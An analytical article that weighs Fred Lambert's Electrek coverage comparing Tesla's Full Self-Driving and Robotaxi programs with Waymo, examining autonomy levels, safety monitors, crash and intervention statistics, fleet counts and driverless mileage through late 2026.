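# Fred Lambert's comparisons of Tesla Full Self-Driving with Waymo and other driverless services

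## What Lambert compares, and what counts as driverless

Fred Lambert is the editor in chief of Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles and renewable energy. He regularly compares Tesla's self-driving programs with Waymo, an Alphabet-owned company that offers taxi rides in cars with no driver, and more briefly with other companies' driverless services. He usually concludes that Waymo is far ahead. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what counts as self-driving. Tesla sells software that drives a car while its owner watches the road, but since January 2026 it has also offered some rides in cars with no driver. By that autumn, it offered enough of these rides that some of Lambert's older statements were out of date.

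Lambert came to the subject as an enthusiast. According to Inverse's mid-2019 profile, *Electrek Editor Fred Lambert Is a Driving Force in Electric Transportation*, he was selling doors in Quebec and moderating the Tesla forum on Reddit in early 2015 when Seth Weintraub asked him to write for Electrek, which Weintraub had started as a hobby blog about his own Tesla. Electrek credits him as the first journalist to try Autopilot, Tesla's early driver-assistance system. By the time of the profile, he owned two Teslas and some Tesla stock, and had referred more than 50 buyers to the company, enough to earn a free sports car. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had nonetheless called him "de facto anti-Tesla" in April 2019.

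Lambert was fairly hopeful about driverless Teslas then. Musk had predicted a million of them working as taxis in 2020. Lambert told Inverse he would be "pleasantly shocked" if that happened, but he thought a service might come in "maybe two or three years". It took six years, and the service began with Tesla employees in the cars. In 2024 he sold all his Tesla shares. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Antics Cause Tesla Superfan Journalist To Sell His Shares* quotes a post in which he wrote that he no longer trusted Musk and thought AI, self-driving and robots had pushed sustainable transport aside at the company. Disappointment probably accounts for some of the sharpness in his later articles, but it has no bearing on whether his figures are right.

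Most of those articles report the news first and then give Lambert's opinion under the heading "Electrek's Take", though his opinion of Tesla often appears in the news section too.

### The test Lambert applies

Lambert holds that a company has achieved autonomy only when it removes the human who catches the car's mistakes, however well the car drives under supervision. In Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* (September 2025), he wrote that Tesla's software could do nearly everything a driver does, but not reliably over tens of thousands of miles. He said that to prove him wrong, Tesla would have to publish data on disengagements (the moments when a human takes over from the software) covering millions of miles, and then "operate rider-only, like Waymo".

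The test is weak without the second condition. Taking the employee out of the car is a business decision, and a reckless company could make it years before a careful one with better software. Published data would give outsiders some way to tell the two companies apart.

Lambert gave a reason for the first condition on 27 August 2026, in Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, while explaining Waymo's argument that a company cannot reach full autonomy by steadily improving a driver-assistance product. On that view, rare and dangerous situations become apparent only when there is "no human to catch the mistakes". Lambert did not adopt the whole argument, writing "Is Waymo right? I don't know" before adding that Waymo was certainly ahead. He leaves open whether Tesla's route can lead to autonomy, but claims that Tesla has not got there, or at least not as far as Waymo has.

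### Levels, monitors and remote operators

Engineers describe these differences with a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 4, the software does all of the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city or fair weather. If something fails, the car must bring itself to safety, for example by pulling over, without relying on a human to step in. The company running a Level 4 taxi service, rather than anyone in the car, is responsible for how the car drives.

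Level 4 means that a car drives itself within set limits, so Tesla's taxis can still count as Level 4 if they work only inside a small zone. Waymo's cars keep to mapped zones too. Lambert's complaint about the small zone is a fair criticism of Musk, who spent years promising owners a car that would drive itself anywhere.

Safety monitors make it harder to say which rides count as driverless. When Tesla began its taxi service, an employee sat in the front passenger seat, without a driver's controls but with a finger on a button that would stop the car. The rides looked driverless on video because the driver's seat was empty, but the employee was still supervising. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, describes a ride that July on which the car failed to respond to a railroad crossing as a train approached, and the monitor had to stop it. The following month, a monitor got out in the middle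 of traffic to take over the driver's seat. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* (2025) treated this as evidence that Tesla cared more about appearances than safety.

An employee on board shows that the company is still testing, which is not a scandal in itself. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes Brad Templeton, a longtime writer on self-driving cars, who points out that every company in the field has tested this way and that Waymo did so for a decade.

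Lambert went further in September 2025, when Tesla extended the service to highways and moved the monitor into the driver's seat. He argued that this turned the system back into Level 2, and suspected that Tesla wanted to avoid a new Texas law on driverless vehicles that took effect the same day. The timing fits, but his reasoning about levels is shaky. SAE assigns a level according to what the maker designed the system to do, so a Level 4 prototype stays Level 4 while an employee rides along to test it. Lambert himself noted that October, in Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*, that Tesla was reporting its taxi crashes to the federal regulator as crashes of an automated driving system rather than of driver assistance. He is still right on the practical point that a person ready to use the steering wheel and pedals can catch the software's mistakes, whatever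 its level.

Remote operators are even harder to classify, because the term covers different jobs. Some help a car that has stopped and cannot continue on its own, either by advising it or by moving it out of the way. A car that gets this help can still pass Lambert's test. Others might watch a moving car and intervene before an error causes a crash, which would make them remote safety monitors.

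Lambert suspected Tesla of relying heavily on people outside the car. In January 2026, in Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*, he pointed to a photograph of the company's control room with steering wheels in the background. He called remote supervision responsible, but said nobody should confuse it with having solved self-driving. The photograph suggests that staff could drive the cars remotely, but it does not show how often they did, or whether they were correcting errors or rescuing stuck vehicles. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that staff currently move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), but this does not establish how often they do so or whether they also correct driving errors.

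Having remote staff can also count in a company's favor. In 2024, Understanding AI's *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* proposed that the world would know Tesla was serious about robotaxis when it began hiring remote operators. Waymo has remote staff too, so merely having them can't distinguish the two companies.

### Tesla's two programs

Tesla uses similar language for two different things, and a good many arguments about its progress slide from one to the other.

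Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 driver-assistance software in customers' own cars. It can change lanes and make turns, but the person at the wheel must watch the road and is responsible for what the car does. Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about the software (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). When that article appeared on 24 November 2026, drivers still had to watch the road.

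Tesla Robotaxi is a service in which passengers use an app to summon a car from Tesla's own fleet, and Tesla employees do any supervising. A few days before the launch, in Electrek's *Tesla releases details about ‘Robotaxi’ launch*, Lambert called the service "completely different" from the unsupervised driving that Tesla had long promised car buyers. By September 2025 he was also calling it just FSD (Supervised) with some ride-hailing software added.

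Those two statements are more consistent than they seem, because the first is about what Tesla had promised its customers and the second is about the technology in the taxis. But the second described a fleet with an employee in every car, so it doesn't apply to later taxis with nobody on board to supervise.

Tesla now plans to bring the programs together. On its earnings call of 21 October 2026, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and described it as owners adding their vehicles to the Robotaxi fleet. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, concluded that an owner's car would then drive itself only where the taxis already run. Musk talked about such a network again at the December meeting but gave no start date.

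He also said that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs before the end of the month. The Cybercab is a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner could not supervise it in the usual way. Tesla has also not finished the software that would let an owner free a Cybercab that gets stuck. For now, anyone using FSD in their own car has to watch the road.

### From 2020 to December 2026

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) counts Waymo's rider-only miles, those with no human driver or monitor in the car, from that year. Waymo has added cities in stages. In Austin, it tested for six months with a safety driver and six months without one before opening a commercial service in early 2025. By 1 September 2026, it was open to the public in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo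 opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* (Lambert, 2026).

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025. The service had about ten Model Y cars and a flat fare of $4.20, and most of the invited riders were prominent online supporters of Tesla, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. A safety monitor rode in every car.

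The first rides without a safety monitor in the car came on 22 January 2026, but a rider's video showed other Teslas following the taxis. Lambert and The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* both reported that the monitors were in those cars. Elluswamy said that Tesla was mixing a few unsupervised cars into a fleet that otherwise kept its monitors, and that their share would grow. Lambert told his readers to watch how fast that share grew, what happened to the crash rate, and whether the fleet got bigger. He wrote that if most of the cars still had monitors six months later, people would know the real state of the technology.

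Tesla expanded its unsupervised service in Austin in June, according to iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026). On 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) traces the evidence to two weeks of observations by Robotaxi Tracker, a community website that follows the cars.

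Tesla had roughly done in Austin what Lambert asked for on the first of his three measures, but a month late. Lambert did not mention this in his article of 27 August, where he described Robotaxi as a small service that had launched with human monitors and had driven few unsupervised miles. A reader living in the service area wrote in the comments that the cars were now always unsupervised, though he rarely saw one.

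The Cybercab began carrying the public in limited parts of Austin on 3 September 2026. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla cannot put a monitor back in a driver's seat. Federal safety standards generally require those controls, and Tesla had not announced an exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said on 4 September that it was evaluating the situation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

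By Lambert's count, Tesla's service ran in six US metropolitan areas by 21 October, mostly in small zones. Every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver. Lambert attributed this to Tesla's reluctance to give California's regulator the data required for any system above Level 2, so by his account Tesla had still not met the second half of his test.

Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that most of Tesla's taxis were in Texas and Florida at the start of December. The Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas and was due in Miami on 10 December. Las Vegas and Arizona were named as the next places for the service. Kothari still ranked Waymo first in the country for paid driverless rides and number of cities served.

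Lambert compares the companies using three kinds of evidence. The first is supervised driving, mainly how often a human has to take over from Tesla's software. The second is how much driverless service each company provides, measured in miles, rides, vehicles and cities. The third is the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, which he compares with the miles they have driven.

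## What supervised driving can show about driverless driving

Tesla's main evidence for its software is the crash record of customers who use FSD (Supervised). In autumn 2025 the company shared a chart of miles driven per crash as proof that FSD was safer than human drivers, while Musk mocked Waymo's 2,500 cars as "rookie numbers". Lambert replied in Electrek's *Is Elon Musk delusional or lying about Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’?* that the chart did not prove FSD was safer.

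Lambert had several complaints about Tesla's comparison of FSD with the national average. Tesla counted only crashes hard enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, and it disclosed neither the number of crashes nor the miles. FSD did much of its driving on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while the national average covered every kind of road. Teslas are also newer than most American cars, and he thought their owners were less likely to crash anyway. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and many switch it off in bad weather or on difficult streets, so crashes there count as human-driven crashes.

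Better data could fix all of that, but it wouldn't answer Lambert's main objection: "It's not FSD versus humans, it's FSD plus humans versus humans." When the software makes a mistake and the driver corrects it, the mile counts as safe in Tesla's statistics. A flawless version of the chart would help an owner decide whether to turn FSD on, but it wouldn't show how the car drives with no one in the driver's seat.

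A supervising driver can also make the system's safety record worse. In June 2026 a Tesla with FSD engaged crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had manually overridden the system before the crash.

### What Tesla published next

On 14 November 2025 Tesla released a fuller report. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* gives the report's definitions. A "major collision" is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts against FSD if the driver takes over at the last moment. The report also separated highways from other roads and added a category for minor collisions.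 By February 2026 Tesla was also publishing the numbers of crashes and miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

That answered some of Lambert's complaints, but the comparison with the average American driver remained poor. Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own cars with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which involve no airbag deployment. The same federal data list airbag crashes separately, as Reuters reported in an investigation that Lambert covered in Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* (2026). Tesla says the towing figures are the closest match to its own definition. When a University of Michigan researcher used airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell from Tesla's claimed "10 times safer" to about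 three times. Even that figure compares Teslas averaging 4.1 years old with a national fleet averaging 12.8.

The better comparison, which Tesla also prefers, is with Teslas that people drive themselves. 金融界's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gives US figures from mid-2026 of one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Teslas using FSD therefore went about 2.5 times as far between major collisions. The ratio rises to more than eight if FSD is instead compared with Tesla's figure for the national average, one per 660,000 miles.

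Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, gives more detail on road types. In North America in 2025, highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features, so Lambert was right about the mix of roads. The mix can't explain the whole gap, though, because FSD had fewer major collisions on every type of road, from 40% fewer on local streets to 69% fewer on arterials. Tesla acknowledges that these figures do not control for weather, traffic or time of day, so they don't answer Lambert's point about drivers choosing the easier miles. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newer computer, while the manual figures seem to cover nearly the whole fleet.

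Some crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked NHTSA to look into Tesla's five-second window, because the agency's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The office also noted that a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications may never reach Tesla's database. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on automated vehicle safety, lists many more problems and concludes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

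In Tesla's latest report, from October 2026, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose to 42%, from 36% in the November 2025 report, and miles per collision fell (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). Miles per collision could have fallen partly because owners used FSD on harder streets, even if the software had not got worse.

Tesla more or less agrees with Lambert's main objection. In its European evidence, it attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and it warns regulators against judging the system only by how well the software performs its maneuvers. That is a reasonable defense of a Level 2 product, but figures that depend partly on the driver cannot show that the car is ready to drive alone.

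### Miles between interventions

A more direct way to judge the software is to count how often a human has to take over. Miles per intervention is the distance driven divided by the number of takeovers. The best-known public figures come from the FSD Community Tracker, where volunteers report their drives. A disengagement counts as critical there if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. A disengagement because the car chose the wrong lane is non-critical.

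Hetzner reported that the tracker showed about 340 miles per critical disengagement in July 2025. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* gives a figure of about 1,950 for version 14 of the software by June 2026, nearly a sixfold improvement in a year. Lambert accepts a similar figure and says he often drives hundreds of miles without intervening.

The measure is sensitive to sample size and road type. An early release of version 14 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, then appeared to get much worse when more people received it. Roth found that the peak came from a handful of early users and that a single bad event could halve the figure. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that the tracker's figure for city driving alone was just 40 miles between critical interventions.

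In August 2026 Tesla advertised more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a post on an accessory seller's blog. That is about 13 times the tracker's June figure. The difference is hard to interpret without Tesla's definition of an intervention.

Even an accurate rate of critical interventions does not show how many of them prevented a crash. Suppose one in 100 would otherwise have ended in a major collision. At 1,950 miles per critical intervention, an unsupervised car would have a major collision every 195,000 miles, about 11 times as often as manually driven Teslas. The car would match those Teslas only if no more than about one in 1,100 critical interventions prevented a major collision. The tracker cannot show the real share, because a driver who takes over never finds out what the car would have done.

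Demonstration drives are even weaker evidence. At the June rate, a passenger could expect about one critical intervention in every 65 thirty-mile trips, so most rides would need none. A thousand taxis each driving 100 miles a day would face about 51 situations daily that called for one.

### The driver who stops watching

A high number of miles per intervention may also mean that drivers are missing the car's mistakes. Lambert made this argument about himself in mid-2026, in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*. He estimated that 2,000 miles without a critical intervention meant 30 to 40 hours of watching a car do everything correctly. He also cited research that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after an automated system hands back control. At highway speed, the car travels several hundred feet in that time.

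Google met this problem more than a decade ago, when it lent early self-driving cars to employees for their commutes. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (dshr, 2026) recounts that in-car cameras recorded people climbing into the back seat while the car was moving. Google then gave up on designs that expected a passenger to take over. The same post describes a crash involving Raffi Krikorian, the former head of Uber's self-driving division. He had been using FSD for three years when his Tesla behaved oddly in a turn. He grabbed the wheel, but the car hit a wall.

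Tesla says its driver monitoring works. In its European evidence, only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came after a warning to an inattentive driver. That is somewhat encouraging, but a monitoring system can check where someone is looking more easily than whether they are ready to act.

Supervised crash figures are a poor guide to driverless ones because they can be too low or too high. An attentive driver prevents crashes that the software's mistakes would have caused, while an inattentive one may fail to prevent a crash that a system designed to stop safely on its own would have avoided.

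### The "false summit"

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the driver-assistance route to autonomy a "false summit", a ledge that looks like the top of the mountain from below. Lambert discussed three of the ten lessons in his article of 27 August 2026, and he read all three as criticism of Tesla.

Waymo argues that people handle strange situations without noticing, so billions of supervised miles may contain few examples of what a car does when it is stuck. It concludes that a safe Level 4 system has to be purpose-built, tested on closed courses and then improved by driving with nobody in the car.

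There is good evidence for the first part. In 2024, Understanding AI described how driverless cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise blocked fire trucks in San Francisco because they were too cautious and stopped. The problem appeared only after the safety drivers had gone, because a person at the wheel would have moved the car within seconds.

But this shows only that supervised miles are not enough. A company might still start with driver assistance and collect driverless miles later, and Waymo itself spent about a decade testing with people in its cars. The design may be the more serious difficulty, because a driver-assistance system can hand a confusing situation to its driver, whereas a driverless car must be able to find a safe place to stop and get help. Tesla would have to add these abilities, but Waymo's argument doesn't rule that out.

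Waymo also has an interest in persuading regulators that there are no shortcuts, as Axios points out in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Lambert was right to say "I don't know" about whether Waymo's theory is correct.

### Cameras, lidar and black boxes

Tesla relies on cameras to see the road, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, defended the extra sensors in a talk that Lambert covered for Electrek on 4 August 2026 (*Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*).

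Dolgov conceded that people drive with their eyes, and that cameras are a sensible choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching a human. But he claimed that with "weak sensing", safety stops improving too early for a car that must be much better than a human. He described reliability in nines (99%, then 99.9%, and so on), with each extra nine taking about ten times the effort of the last. A camera-only system might therefore improve quickly and give an excellent demonstration, then stop improving before it is good enough for a driverless service.

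In one of his examples, a Waymo's lidar detected a pedestrian the camera could barely see in a Phoenix dust storm. In another, a Waymo drove itself back to its depot on its remaining sensors after a branch got stuck on it. These cases show that extra sensors help, but not what the limits of cameras are, or whether a camera-only car could stay safe by slowing down or stopping when it can't see.

Lambert overstated the evidence when he wrote that Tesla's robotaxi crash rate matched "the exact ceiling" Dolgov had described. Tesla and Waymo differ in their software, maps and experience as well as their sensors, so a crash rate can't isolate the effect of the sensors.

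Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, takes the opposite view. A February 2026 post by Sawyer Merritt, which Finviz reproduced, quotes him as saying that cameras already capture enough information and that self-driving is "an AI problem". Musk has also long objected to the price of lidar, but that objection is getting weaker. Lambert reports hearing that a complete Waymo vehicle will soon cost around $60,000, perhaps $20,000 more than Tesla's, though he names no source.

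Waymo also warns about end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data into driving commands without separate, hand-designed stages. Engineers may struggle to work out why such a network made a particular decision. Waymo uses large neural networks too, but adds an independent system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law and can block a dangerous one. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

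Lambert adds that Tesla's updates often improve the system overall but make parts of it worse. Roth's analysis gives this some support. Build 14.3.2 brought back navigation failures and sudden braking for no reason, though the rate of critical disengagements did not get worse. An opaque system may be safe, but outsiders would need a great deal of driving data to be confident that it is, and more after each major update.

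### Tesla's case, and what happened in Austin

The best argument for Tesla is the scale it could reach if its approach works. In early 2026 its customers were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD. At that rate, they matched Waymo's driverless total as of that summer, about 220 million miles, every 11 days. They pay for the cars and encounter rare situations at no cost to Tesla. Tesla trains the same software on data from roads everywhere, so a new city might need more data and a permit rather than a new engineering project. According to Roth, Tesla makes about 1.8 million cars a year, while Waymo has a fleet of about 3,000. If the software becomes good enough, Tesla could in principle turn a huge number of cars into taxis with an update.

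The argument depends heavily on that "if." Roth's own projection, based on only six data points, is that FSD will take until about 2031 to become as reliable as Waymo was when it removed its safety drivers. Customer data also lack the notes that Waymo's test drivers wrote about each mistake. Tesla's expansion has taken more effort than the argument suggests. Reuters found that the company filmed the Austin zone extensively before the launch and doubled its data-labeling staff in Utah to about 300, mostly to make that one service run well. The software may not always need such careful preparation, but Tesla has yet to show that it can do without it.

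Still, Tesla has got further than its critics expected. On 20 January 2026, Lambert wrote in Electrek (2026) that there was no evidence Tesla could reach Level 4 with its current hardware. Two days later, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a monitor on board. Motorhead counted nearly 2 million miles driven by the driverless fleet by the end of September. Software that grew out of a driver-assistance product, using cameras and no lidar, can therefore support at least a limited driverless service. The phrase "false summit" is wrong if it means that this route leads nowhere.

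Dolgov's narrower claim still stands, because he never denied that cameras could get a car to roughly human performance. According to *More On Robotaxis* (dshr, 2026), Elluswamy cited the first 380,000 unsupervised miles, with "zero notable incidents", as support for using cameras alone. But Tesla decides what counts as notable, and the distance is too short to support that conclusion. At the rate for manually driven Teslas, even 2 million miles would produce only about one major collision, and quite possibly none.

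## Counts of driverless miles, rides and vehicles

Counting driverless service avoids the problem of an attentive driver helping the car, because nobody on board supervises it. But the counting is difficult. Counts of Tesla's driverless fleet in May 2026 put it at 20, 39 or 42 cars, depending on who counted and how.

### Registered cars and active cars

The figure of 42 came from the state of Texas, which began requiring companies to register their automated vehicles that month. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) compared it with 577 for Waymo. Registration figures are official, but they may include cars that are not in use.

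The other two figures came from Robotaxi Tracker, the community website that Lambert relies on for most of his fleet counts. Volunteers photograph a car and submit its license plate, and an administrator checks the entry. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) counted all 39 unsupervised Teslas on the site's list. Lambert counted only the 20 seen in the previous seven days. The full list can include idle cars, but counting only recent sightings leaves out any car that nobody photographed that week.

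According to Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, the site may significantly undercount fleets. It uses Waymo's official totals for the company's growth chart because volunteers have found too few of its cars. A chart of the Tesla and Waymo fleets therefore compares sightings of Teslas with Waymo's official totals, which tends to make Tesla's fleet look smaller.

Lambert compared two different measures of fleet size in Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows*. He wrote that the unsupervised fleet had fallen from 25 cars in late April to 20 in May, and apologized for having reported growth too early. But the April figure included every car discovered so far, while the May figure included only cars active in the past week. His article puts the number of active cars in April at about 17, so that number had risen. He also cited a chart showing a peak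 around the start of April, so the fleet may have shrunk since then, but his headline numbers don't show it.

### Rides, service areas and miles

Paid rides show whether people use a service. Waymo was providing more than 500,000 a week by June 2026, and Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports a target of 1 million by the end of the year. Not all paid rides are driverless, however. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026) puts Tesla's total at 2.4 million paid miles by the end of the second quarter, of which at most about a sixth were unsupervised.

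A company can easily inflate its service area by drawing a large zone and putting only a few cars in it. Musk forecast in July 2025 that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of that year (CleanTechnica, *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss*, 2025), but Tesla fell far short. Coverage is also patchy within the zones. EVwire (2026) reported in November that Tesla picked riders up at the door in only 69% of its advertised area across six cities.

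Weekly driverless miles are probably the best single measure of current scale. They exclude parked cars and rides with a safety monitor, though they include trips without a passenger, such as the drive to a pickup. Cumulative miles are a better guide to experience, but they never fall, so a company that started early keeps a large lead even if its service stalls.

### The Bay Area cars and the "rookie numbers"

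When Musk called Waymo's 2,500 cars "rookie numbers" in November 2025, Tesla had about 30 taxis in Austin, by Lambert's estimate, and just over 100 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Lambert does not count the Bay Area cars as robotaxis, because a Tesla employee sits in the driver's seat. He noted in Electrek that Tesla had not applied for an autonomous driving permit in California. The state's Public Utilities Commission asked Tesla to clear up "public confusion" between its human-driven service in California and its service in Texas, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla's "Robotaxi" Service Is Causing Confusion In California*.

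The exclusion is correct under Lambert's test, but the test also excludes Tesla's 30 cars in Austin, which all had safety monitors at the time, so Waymo had 2,500 driverless taxis and Tesla had none.

Lambert broke his own rule in the May 2026 article, where he wrote that Tesla's total active fleet had "collapsed" from 165 cars to 34. Of the 131 cars no longer active, 98 were Bay Area cars with human drivers, which he said in the same article were never truly robotaxis. Losing them did not reduce Tesla's driverless service, though it may have hurt the company's ride business.

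In the "rookie numbers" article, Lambert also predicted that Tesla, which he thought was hiring thousands of drivers, would soon put them in Model Ys with Robotaxi stickers in several cities so that Musk could claim a bigger fleet than Waymo's. That did not happen. The Bay Area fleet shrank, and most of the later growth came in Texas and Florida, where Tesla runs cars without drivers. Musk eventually declared victory over Waymo, but he cited driverless miles rather than fleet size.

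### "Never a real contest"

In October 2026, a user on X posted a chart of driverless miles in Austin and suggested that the battle for the city might already be over. Musk replied, "It was never a real contest." Lambert answered on 27 October.

The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, which in this case used the companies' own reports instead of sightings. Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending 18 October, up 30% from the week before and their highest weekly total so far. Musk compared that with 406,000 miles for Waymo, but Waymo's figure was a weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

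The difference was only 8%. Waymo was growing so fast nationally that its driving in Austin had quite likely grown by that much since the spring, in which case Tesla was not ahead there.

Lambert then compared the companies across all markets. Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week, seven times as many. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did across its whole network. Austin accounted for almost 80% of Tesla's driverless miles but about 10% of Waymo's, so Musk had picked the city most favorable to Tesla.

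Lambert's sevenfold ratio has the same flaw as Musk's comparison, since it also compares Tesla's figure for October with Waymo's from the spring. Waymo was probably driving more than 3.90 million miles a week by October, so the real gap was probably wider than Lambert said.

The cumulative gap is far larger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June, including 50.7 million in the second quarter. Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report gave a total of 4.99 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) up to 18 October, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief. Waymo's total is nearly 90 times Tesla's, even without the miles Waymo drove after June.

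### What became of two earlier judgments

On 27 August, Lambert wrote in Electrek that Tesla had driven only 380,000 unsupervised miles, "something Waymo does in a day". His arithmetic is correct, since Waymo covered that distance in about 16 hours at its spring average.

However, the Tesla figure was five weeks old. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported the new total on 3 September, an increase of 620,000 miles in six weeks. The true total when Lambert wrote was probably about double his figure, though Tesla had not yet published it.

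In the same article he saw "no clear evidence" that Tesla was close to software that works anywhere and would then quickly overtake Waymo. Tesla's driverless mileage then rose from an average of about 100,000 miles a week in late July and August to 558,000 in mid-October. That is fast growth, but most of those miles were in a single city, so they are weak evidence that the software can drive anywhere. His judgment on this point therefore holds up better than the tone of the article.

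His next count is unconvincing. In *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, Lambert (2026) reported on 22 September that volunteers had seen only eight Teslas carrying riders in Austin in the previous week, down from more than 100 around the Cybercab launch. He concluded that there had been "no net growth" in 15 months. Tesla had registered 476 vehicles in Texas by then, but he dismissed that number because trackers had seen only 179 of them in the previous 30 days.

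By Motorhead's count, Tesla's driverless total rose from 1 million miles on 3 September to nearly 2 million at the end of the month, or roughly 250,000 miles a week. If Austin accounted for just half of that, eight cars could not have done the driving there, because they would have had to average more than 90 miles an hour, day and night.

A better explanation, based on Lambert's article, is that the number of observers may have fallen sharply, rather than the number of taxis. He noted that ride videos, which had been plentiful, nearly stopped once the influencers Tesla had invited left the city. Those influencers were also the people most likely to report the cars they rode in.

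The October mileage also suggests that the registration figure Lambert dismissed was much closer to the truth than eight. Waymo's fleet of about 3,500 cars averaged roughly 1,100 miles per car each week. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 400 cars to drive 438,000 miles in Austin.

### How quickly Tesla could catch up

Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in 2025 that the company was "maybe lagging by a couple years" behind Waymo (quoted from Electrek in MotorBiscuit, 2025). In Electrek that December, Lambert compared Musk to a racing driver who sees Waymo in his mirror and doesn't realize that Waymo is a lap ahead. He estimated the lag at about five years, counting from when each company took the humans out of its cars.

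Tesla's supporters reply that its growth rate matters more than its current size. Elluswamy called the growth "literally exponential" on the July 2026 earnings call, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Steady percentage growth closes a large gap quickly. Suppose Waymo drives seven times as many miles a week as Tesla and its mileage doesn't grow. If Tesla's mileage grows by a fraction *g* each week, it catches up after *n* weeks, where (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 7, so *n* = ln 7 / ln(1 + *g*). That is about 20 weeks at 10% weekly growth and about seven at 30%, the rate in Austin in mid-October.

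If Waymo's mileage doubles every year, it grows by about 1.3% a week. Tesla would then need about 24 weeks to catch up if its own mileage grew by 10% a week, or eight weeks at 30%. The timing depends much more on whether Tesla can sustain such rates than on Waymo's growth.

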